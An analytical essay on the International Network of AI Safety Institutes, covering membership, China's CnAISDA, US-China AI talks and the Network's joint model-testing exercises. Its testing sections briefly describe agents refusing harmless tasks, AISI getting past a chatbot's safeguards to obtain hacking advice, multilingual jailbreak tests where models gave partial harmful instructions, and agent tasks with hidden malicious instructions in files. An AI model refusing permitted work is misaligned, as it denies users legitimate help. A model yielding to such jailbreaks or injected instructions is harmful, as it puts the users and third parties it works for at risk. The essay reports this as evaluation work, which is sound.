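On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That makes 28, and the remaining founder is probably China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. None of the founders named in either article belongs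 to the Network.

WAICO's membership leans towards developing countries, as expected, but several founders also take part in Western-led initiatives. Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration and adheres to the OECD's principles, Laos is in the friends group of the Hiroshima Process, and Kazakhstan backed the Call for Control. These governments evidently joined WAICO without changing sides.

This is also a fairly weak test of the theory. Guey and colleagues attribute the expected membership to WAICO's open membership rule and its development agenda, but China's existing diplomatic and economic ties could have attracted much the same members even under a stricter rule.

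The evidence suggests that the World AI Cooperation Organisation places few, if any, political conditions on membership. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China welcomed all parties to join, and PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes the organisation as open to all sovereign states. On 31 July, only fifteen days after the first ceremony, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed (Fudan University, 2026), bringing the total to at least 36.

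Even with an open invitation, existing members might still vote on each applicant. A better test of openness would be an application from a government that China wanted to keep out. Even the phrase "any sovereign state" requires a political judgement about which governments count as sovereign. In Beijing's view, Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, would not qualify.

If the 2001 theory is right, easy entry also makes it harder to judge members' intentions. A government can join WAICO while giving up little, so its signature is weak evidence of how much it will contribute.

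For GPAI, a firm answer would require comparing the two full membership lists. WAICO and neighbouring Western-led groups share some members, which suggests that governments are less neatly divided than the study's chart of two opposing corners implies.

### A proposal for three kinds of membership

The Network does not have to choose between staying at ten and admitting everyone. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three tiers:

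- Core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources. In return they would need strong cybersecurity and would help to run the Network, for example by hosting meetings.
- Associate members would be countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning. They would join working groups and use some shared resources, but would not vote. This tier could also suit a country that core members hesitate to work with closely, such as China.
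- Observers could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies. They would contribute expertise to particular projects and have no formal part in decisions.

Other international organisations, including the World Trade Organization, have tiers of this kind. The Network could also try out a newcomer in a working group with a fixed end date. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and members would have learned from it before deciding on a longer commitment.

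Adan and colleagues see several reasons to enlarge the Network. AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons could threaten any country, and shared methods make governments less likely to develop incompatible rules. Some countries close to the frontier of AI development, such as the United Arab Emirates, are not members. New members might know less about AI safety on average but could bring money, staff and facilities. CSIS adds that developing countries may notice risks that current members and their companies have missed.

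The main argument against enlargement is that a larger group may get less done. CSIS, whose report received funding from Microsoft, warns that even countries with similar values may lack the expertise to contribute, which would make cooperation harder. It suggests the Network could reach such countries through partnerships with bodies like the OECD and the G20. Adan and colleagues share the concern about expertise and add that new members may have weaker cybersecurity.

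The worry about expertise seems manageable. A member that lacks the skills for one project can leave it to others, and associates couldn't block decisions because they would have no vote. Security is a more serious worry, though how much more depends on what the members share. Adan and colleagues themselves advise companies not to give the whole Network access to unreleased models, partly because the details could help others copy dangerous capabilities. Companies would probably prefer to keep dealing directly with the American and British institutes. If the most sensitive material stays in those bilateral arrangements, a new member can leak less, though it also gains less by joining.

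Under a tiered system, some governments might resent a lower rank than they had expected. If the proposal had been applied strictly in November 2024, Kenya and Australia would probably have been associates instead of full members, because they had not yet committed to creating institutes. If core members had to have a national institute, small countries might build one mainly to qualify. Adan and colleagues consider that wasteful and suggest that regional institutes could each represent several countries.

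### No published procedure for admission

The Network does not appear to have adopted these tiers or published any other formal admission procedure. It had no formal process for deciding eligibility when Adan and colleagues wrote in 2024. NIST called the ten founders "initial members", which implied that others might follow, but AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting still gave no criteria for joining.

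In practice, the ten members probably have to agree on any newcomer, since they have tended to work by consensus. An interested government can build an institute, work with individual members and ask to join, but it cannot know whether that will be enough. This applies even to Germany, the most likely newcomer.

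## Strategic competition and China's place outside the network

China is not a member of the Network, although it has some of the world's leading AI companies and, since February 2025, a body that it presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Outsiders cannot check whether it would qualify. Rivalry with the United States probably explains much of its absence, but rivalry blocks some kinds of cooperation more than others. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began arranging bilateral versions of some of the exchanges that the Network's members have with each other.

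### How rivalry can block a deal that helps both sides

Relative gains are what a state gains from cooperation compared with what its rival gains. A state that expects to compete with its partner later, perhaps militarily, has to consider relative gains as well as its own benefit, so it may reject a project that would leave it better off if the partner would gain more.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988:

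U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. U is the deal's overall value to the state, and the state cooperates if U is above zero.

Suppose that joint testing of AI models would bring a benefit of 4 to one state and 6 to its rival, and that k is how much each state cares about the gap between them. The first state values the deal at U = 4 − 2k, so it joins only if k is below 2. If k is 3, for example, U is −2 and the state refuses. The rival values the deal at 6 + 2k, so it would join however much it cares about the gap. When k is above 2, the state that expects to gain less therefore blocks the project, and it forgoes a benefit of 4 while its rival forgoes 6.

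To solve this, the rival could hand over something worth 1, such as extra test results, so that each side gained 5 and k no longer mattered. Or the two could pick a smaller project with a more even split. If agreeing on a definition of an AI incident were worth 2 to the first state and 2.5 to its rival, the first would accept at any k below 4, although it would gain only half as much as from joint testing. Between friendly states k is close to zero, so the United States can work with Kenya in the Network even if Kenya gains more.

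Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, and higher in security matters than in economic ones. In 1991 Robert Powell, another political scientist, objected that the formula treats k as a given part of what a state wants, when the fear of a rival's gains is what needs explaining. Saying that two states failed to cooperate because k was high therefore explains little. In Powell's own model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that falls behind may later be attacked. Cooperation breaks down when the losses from war would be small enough to make it a real option, because a partner's larger gain is then dangerous. If the losses would be too great, the partner cannot use its advantage, and the states accept the same unequal deal.

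Powell's version suits AI better, because the same two governments may reasonably accept one project while refusing another. A government can do little against a rival with that rival's warning that an AI system has escaped its operators' control, but it can do a great deal with a technique for drawing out a model's hidden skill at cyberattacks. Rivalry should therefore block exchanges with a military or commercial use and leave some room for the rest. Nobody has measured these gains for any real AI project, so the formula shows how a refusal could be rational but cannot prove that one took place.

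### From Bletchley to a Chinese counterpart

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative days before the Bletchley summit. Some people fiercely opposed inviting China to the summit, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. China still attended, with a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration.

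Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments there, but the Chinese government did not sign the statement that founded the Network. China was not a member when the Network first met that November, but individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina.

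Three months later, in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. The summit's official list of side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. According to the association's website, its purpose was to represent China in dialogue and collaboration with such institutes around the world.

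China has continued to call for global governance of AI since then. It signed the 2025 Paris statement and led the founding of WAICO. On 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, though both ask for much the same thing. China may object to who drafted those texts or to what they say about testing and outside evaluation, but it has not had to say publicly which.

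### What CnAISDA is and what it can do

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

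The fullest account of CnAISDA is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. It finds that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, and it imposed no safety requirements on Chinese developers.

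Three CnAISDA members (CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy) have tested whether models produce content that the government considers harmful to China's image, and whether they could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The chemical tests resemble work at the Western institutes, though Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good the tests were. If China joined the Network, these laboratories would presumably do the technical work and CnAISDA would represent them.

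A coalition has a political advantage at home, because the government does not have to choose one institution over the others. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing bodies, and Canada and France belong to the Network. CnAISDA differs from many of the newer institutes mainly in its focus on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which was also the focus of the first institutes.

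CnAISDA's influence depends largely on the people involved, who include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The group is centred on Tsinghua University, where CnAISDA has its listed address and telephone number.

A foreign institute could be worried by CnAISDA's unclear link to the state and by the involvement of CCID. CnAISDA's leaders say that they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but they could not establish the exact relationship. DigiChina saw no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office, though all its members work under state supervision. It could therefore be hard for a foreign partner to know who would see the information it shared. CCID has little background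 in AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor industry's association, and part of it provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent the interests of industrial development among members who care more about safety.

CnAISDA's name also includes "development", and its word for "safety", *anquan*, can equally mean "security". Balancing development and security is one of Xi's main political themes. A Chinese official who endorses AI *anquan* may therefore have in mind the risks that concern the British institute, the control of information, or both. Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. By mid-2025, CnAISDA had not led to strict domestic safety testing of Chinese frontier models.

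### Excluded, held back, or both

DigiChina recorded three explanations that observers offered in private for China's absence from the Network in 2024. In two of them, China held back. Its ministries may have moved too slowly to create an unfamiliar kind of body, or its officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation. The third explanation is that the organisers may have kept China out because they wanted only like-minded partners.

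Some evidence suggests that China was preparing a body before the Network met. In September 2024, the Internet Archive saved a website that used CnAISDA's Chinese name with a slightly different English translation. Yet experts in Beijing reported in late October and early November that China had not announced its counterpart. Someone seems to have had the plan ready, or nearly ready, and waited. Either slow ministries or fear of embarrassment could explain the delay. However, the early site named no people or organisations, so it may not have been an official project.

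DigiChina concluded that China was kept out at least partly because it lacked an institute. That cannot have been the whole reason, because the founders admitted Kenya and Australia without one and could have done the same for China. The Seoul Declaration's reference to democratic values also suggests a preference for like-minded partners. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence dates from 2026, so it is better evidence about why China is absent now than about why it was absent at the founding.

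Since February 2025 China has had a body that could represent it in the Network, so the lack of one no longer explains its absence. That absence doesn't show that the members are keeping China out, because the Network has not admitted anyone since 2024, not even India, which also has an institute. There is also no public record that China applied or that a member vetoed it.

China was therefore most likely left out in 2024 because the founders preferred governments they already worked with and China had not announced a counterpart. Since then, American opposition has probably been the main obstacle. An open Chinese application would test this, so China has good reason not to apply openly unless it expects to succeed.

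### The argument that testing together would leak secrets

The security case for keeping China out of the Network runs as follows:

1. Testing frontier models exposes sensitive knowledge.
2. A rival would exploit that knowledge.
3. Nobody can separate the sensitive part of the work from the rest.

If all three are true, no safe form of membership exists. Each is partly true.

Some testing exposes sensitive knowledge, and how much depends on what the institutes share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information by whether it includes a company's confidential research and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. Under this approach, the British and American institutes should share information if the answer to both questions is clearly no, withhold it for now if either answer is yes, and decide doubtful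 cases individually. Thurnherr also rated how far sharing each kind of information would build consensus, trust and skills among the members.

| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluations and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | early research findings; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; test results, once the model is public |
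| Withhold from the Network | test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets; detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

These ratings are one researcher's reasoned judgements, not measurements of past leaks, and the categories are broad. Thurnherr was also writing about the Network without China. If a strategic rival joined, it would be sensible for the institutes to move much of the middle row into the bottom one, above all the detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. But Thurnherr would withhold the items in the bottom row from the existing members too, apart from any that the institutes shared bilaterally with trusted allies, so the danger of leaking them is no special reason to exclude China.

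The second premise is about what a rival would do with what it learned. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 other researchers from universities and policy institutes identified four risks of joint safety work. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up with the leader, reveal secrets on related subjects such as biological weapons, or give a partner the chance to do harm directly, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The second risk is the problem of relative gains, and CCID's ties to the military industry make it a practical concern in China's case.

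Yet some knowledge does more good than harm in a rival's hands. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A method that reliably stopped an AI system from copying itself without permission could be similar. If Chinese developers used it, everyone would be safer. So the second premise is true of knowledge that makes models more capable, but it is much less worrying for knowledge that only makes them easier to control.

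The sceptics have a good point that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers value it as a safety technique, but it also makes models more useful, so sharing it shares both benefits. Thurnherr also concedes that the line is hard to draw, since safer systems are often more reliable.

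The difficulty varies by area, however. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical safety research against their four risks and found two that may be particularly suitable for rivals. These are verification (ways for one side to check that another is keeping an agreement) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for safety work). Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is much less suitable, because the testers need to know things that governments keep secret. This too is an expert assessment, not an experiment. The team considered the risks of each area but did not estimate the benefits, and did not claim to have found the best areas.

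Enemies have worked together on verification before. In the Joint Verification Experiment, late in the Cold War, American and Soviet teams collaborated on methods for checking nuclear activity, which helped the two countries move towards arms control agreements. Neither had to trust the other first, which is why verification appeals to rivals, who need it more than friends do.

Most of what the Network has produced so far is less risky to share with China. Its guidance on evaluation is public, so Chinese researchers can already read it. Its first joint test used a model that anyone could download. The later exercise on AI agents and cybersecurity is a harder case, because the tasks and methods could reveal more than the published results. An institute could leave China out of that project and still include it in work on definitions and reporting.

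The argument therefore supports limits on what a Chinese member could see, but it does not show that China should be excluded entirely. The associate tier that Adan and colleagues proposed, partly with China in mind, would provide such limits.

I think two practical objections are stronger than the argument about leaks.

Two objections to including China would apply even if no secrets leaked. Companies could stop giving the institutes access to unreleased models if they believed, even mistakenly, that a Chinese organisation might learn about them. Members may also speak less frankly about failed tests at the Network's meetings if a rival is present.

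### Talks between experts

Scientists and former officials from the two countries have been holding unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track two", without waiting for their governments. The best known on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Bucknall's co-authors. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

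These meetings create no binding commitments, but they seem to have had some effect in China. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI in the late 2010s. Taking part in the Bletchley summit and in a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI made the subject more respectable in China. After Bletchley, members of the group with foreign contacts developed a body that could talk to the new institutes abroad and still fit Chinese politics. Much of this account rests on interviews, and people who helped found an organisation may overrate their own part in it. But several participants in the international discussions did become leading figures in CnAISDA.

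Ordinary research collaboration is broader than these dialogues. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. But a good deal of knowledge already passes between the two countries through published work, and keeping China out of the Network does not stop that.

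Experts have also tried to add substance to the official talks. In October 2026, a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, covered practical steps for the new government dialogue on AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed directly

The leaders of the United States and China first discussed AI in 2023, when Xi met President Joe Biden. Officials from both countries held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, days before the Network's first meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree on one of the most dangerous uses of AI even though China was not part of the Network, a group for technical testing.

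Talks resumed under Trump, who discussed AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the two signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators did not discuss export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This is roughly what Powell's argument would predict, because chips can add directly to a rival's power and warnings mostly cannot.

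Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Geneva talks came earlier, so this was the first dialogue only within those consultations.

Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced an agreement on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and they nearly match. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text still used "AI". The difference is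 harmless in itself, but it suggests that each government can describe the same agreement in its own way, which could matter more when they have to decide what counts as an incident.

The United States and China have not publicly decided how they would use their channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz said in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what one side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without these details, an official who learns of an incident may not know whether to report it, or to whom.

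There has been less progress on guardrails for AI development itself. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

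Bessent's plan is close to the Network's own work. China would discuss testing methods with the Network's most powerful member while remaining outside the Network. The American government evidently considers some discussion of this kind safe enough to have. It may prefer to hold it in private, where it alone decides what China learns from the American side, rather than in a group where nine other members also have information to share.

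The next leaders' meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control over AI but mentioned no military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained by late November how the agreement would work. Until China confirms it, Bessent's account is best treated as one side's description of a conversation.

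The AI dialogue was also due to meet again in November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place or that the incident channel had started operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Because China treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, a dispute over tariffs could delay the work on AI.

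## The technical capacity needed to take part

China has the technical capacity to contribute to the Network but remains outside it. Most other governments employ few people who could test a frontier model, which may be reason enough not to join. How far this explains their absence depends on the work. Testing an unreleased model takes a large specialist institute, but checking whether a chatbot's refusal makes sense in Kiswahili takes a fluent speaker and clear instructions, and the Network has used both specialist institutes and fluent speakers.

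### What the hardest testing takes

Skilled evaluators are scarce and expensive. By 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, Britain's technology department. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI staff below senior level earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up much higher pay at AI companies. One AISI team needed only about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice.

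Computing power matters more as models improve. An AI agent works through a long task by producing tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token costs money. Testers who stop an agent early to save money may conclude that it cannot do something it would have done with a larger budget. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has priority access to computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

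Developers decide who gets access to an unreleased model, so a government cannot simply buy it. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Network's other eight members did not get it. Even AISI does not learn how companies train their models.

Developers also have to trust an institute to keep their secrets. AISI requires national security vetting for some jobs, which usually means at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and ten for the highest clearance. A government with similar rules would struggle to start quickly by hiring foreign experts.

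The formal requirements for membership are light by comparison. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes refers to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a unit in a ministry can represent a country. The office also does not need legal power over developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost every evaluation body in its sample lacked the power to act on its own findings. Outside the European Union, none of the 20 jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring model developers to undergo evaluation.

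### Budgets and legal standing

Members' budgets differ widely, as figures from 2026 show for four of them.

| Institute | Funding | Place in government |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | £66 million a year | Cabinet Office |
| United States (CAISI) | $10–11 million in fiscal year 2026 | NIST, the standards agency |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | a government department |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | the industry department |

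The Australian and Canadian figures come from Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, a news agency report on an Australian Senate hearing. Australia's institute averages about A$7.5 million a year, compared with roughly A$120 million for AISI, and was still recruiting at the time. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress put CAISI's funding at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $11 million and reported a request for $28 million for the next fiscal year.

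At The Star's exchange rate, AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. CAISI still has good access to models because most leading developers are American. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security purposes, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). A Canadian or Australian institute with the same budget could not count on similar agreements.

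None of the four has regulatory powers, unlike the EU's AI Office. Governments can also reorganise these bodies easily. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a department statement that the American institute would become CAISI, and the UK AISI has moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. A government that wanted to join could probably set up a suitable office without waiting for legislation.

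### First test: three institutes, different scores

The Network's first joint test, of Llama 3.1 405B, was a trial run to find out whether three institutes would get the same result from the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean teams ran three public benchmarks and met every week to compare their work. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and general knowledge in 14 languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

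The teams' mathematics scores for the model differed at first. The American team scored it at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the way their software extracted answers and to limits on how much the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

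On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 with the American team, 77.5 with the Singaporean team and 73.3 with the British team. The American score was higher because the team gave the model more detailed instructions, asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving the prompt, not because anyone had made a mistake. Which score is better depends on whether the tester wants to know how the model performs with basic instructions or what it can do at its best.

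Only the American team ran the language test. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have worsened its performance in the other two languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Second test: ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, completed in February 2025, in which nine members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone could download. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). They translated most of these into nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

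Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and sent out the answers with a marking guide. Each institute then had people judge the answers in one to three languages and compared their judgements with those of a third AI model. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge was useful for a first pass but missed subtle cases. Most languages had few human judges, and the results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

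### Third test: agents

In the third exercise, presented in Vancouver in July 2025, members switched from testing chatbots to testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest the members had run.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the details of the part on fraud and data leaks. Two unnamed models each received 156 tasks per language, in English and eight other languages, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but hid a malicious instruction in a file, or left out something the agent needed to ask about. The members divided up the work:

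- Singapore ran the main tests and led the analysis.
- France supplied tasks from an existing benchmark, and Kenya wrote new ones.
- Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated tasks and judged the results.
- France tried a different prompt for the AI judge, and South Korea varied the models' size and randomness.

The better model passed about 46 percent of its tasks on average, and the other about 23 percent. In the second exercise, the highest pass rates had reached about 99 percent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool, so these figures reflect both unsafe behavior and incompetence. The two AI judges disagreed with human judges in about 23 and 28 percent of cases and were more lenient in most languages.

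In the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more models on public hacking challenges. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined Australia and the AI Office in analysing the transcripts. Raising each agent's limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Stronger models can make better use of a higher limit, so this result is consistent with AISI's warning a year later about tests with low token limits. The testers also found faults in the simulated machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so some failures may have been due more to the test than to the model.

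South Korea and Singapore went on to test comparability on their own. In Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the two countries' institutes gave three models the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios, ten times each. The models handled sensitive data entirely safely in 57, 36 and 14 percent of runs in Singapore's tests, and in 35, 14 and 3 percent in South Korea's. Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed widely because they had built their test systems differently. A regulator that required 50 percent, for example, would have passed the best model on Singapore's results and failed it on South Korea's.

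### Guidance for evaluators with small budgets

Members discussed the shortage of resources at their San Diego meeting in December 2025. They agreed that even evaluators with little money should check their results for serious faults, for instance by reading transcripts. AISI's open questions include what evaluators should prioritize when money, people and time are short.

By the Seoul meeting in July 2026, France's institute had published advice for evaluators. According to AISI's summary, it recommends that they first ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision, then run light tests and go deeper only if those give cause for concern. Singapore's paper for the same meeting dealt with testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions, which is harder than testing the model inside it.

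*Best Practice* (2026), which members of the Network (now called NAAIMES) completed for Seoul, also suits beginners. It explains how to choose an existing benchmark, run it automatically and look for errors. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. These tests cost more and matter most for catastrophic risks. The guide also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A new institute could follow it and still do far less than AISI does.

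### Members with little capacity and outsiders with a lot

Kenya would be the hardest member to explain if capacity decided membership, because it joined without an institute. Its later contribution was modest. It wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks in the third exercise, worked in Kiswahili, and helped with the cybersecurity transcripts. Kore and Dhawan warn in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that institutes in developing countries may become token members if they lack money and skills. That danger is real, but Kenya's part in the tests was more than symbolic. It wrote tasks on phishing and impersonation, and it had speakers of Kiswahili, a language in which models do badly. Kenya did not need much computing power because Singapore ran the models.

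Australia had no institute in 2024 either, but its government drew on researchers at Data61 (part of CSIRO, the national science agency), the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales. With their help, Australia was one of only three members to run the cybersecurity tests. It opened its own institute in 2026, after it had joined the network. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the opening fulfilled a commitment made in Seoul in 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

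Singapore, a small country, has done more of the joint testing than any other member. It helped lead all three exercises, and much of the work ran on Moonshot, its free testing software. It specialised in languages and in coordinating other institutes, which a country can do without having a frontier developer of its own. It had already helped to organise an exercise in which over 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. South Korea has also done more than its membership required, running its own variations on the third exercise and taking part in the later project with Singapore.

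The United States has more technical capacity than any other member, but the reports on the second and third exercises do not list it as a participant. Technical capacity is therefore a poor predictor even of how much a member contributes.

Technical capacity is a worse guide to which countries are outside the Network than to which are inside. China has frontier laboratories, Israel has strong AI research, India has an institute, and Poland has a research centre. Any of them could have done what Kenya did, and probably much more. A lack of capacity might still keep out the many governments that have neither researchers nor a suitable office. But the Network has admitted no new members since its founding, so there is no way to tell whether those governments would join if they had the means.

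### Joining or reading the results for free

A government with little capacity may have the most to gain from membership. Thurnherr argues that what members share can save newcomers from repeating earlier work. Even a capable institute can benefit. In the first joint test, Singapore's mathematics score was more than six points too low, and a team working alone might well have published that score.

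The opposite argument is that such a government can free-ride, using what the members produce without sharing the work. The Network publishes no membership fee, but membership takes staff time. In the third exercise, each additional language meant translating 156 tasks and 132 tools, then reading the records of two agents attempting every task. An outsider can skip this work and download the results. Moonshot, the Network's guide and AISI's testing software, Inspect, are all free. AISI also publishes its broader findings, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced. Outsiders do use this material. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws on the second exercise.

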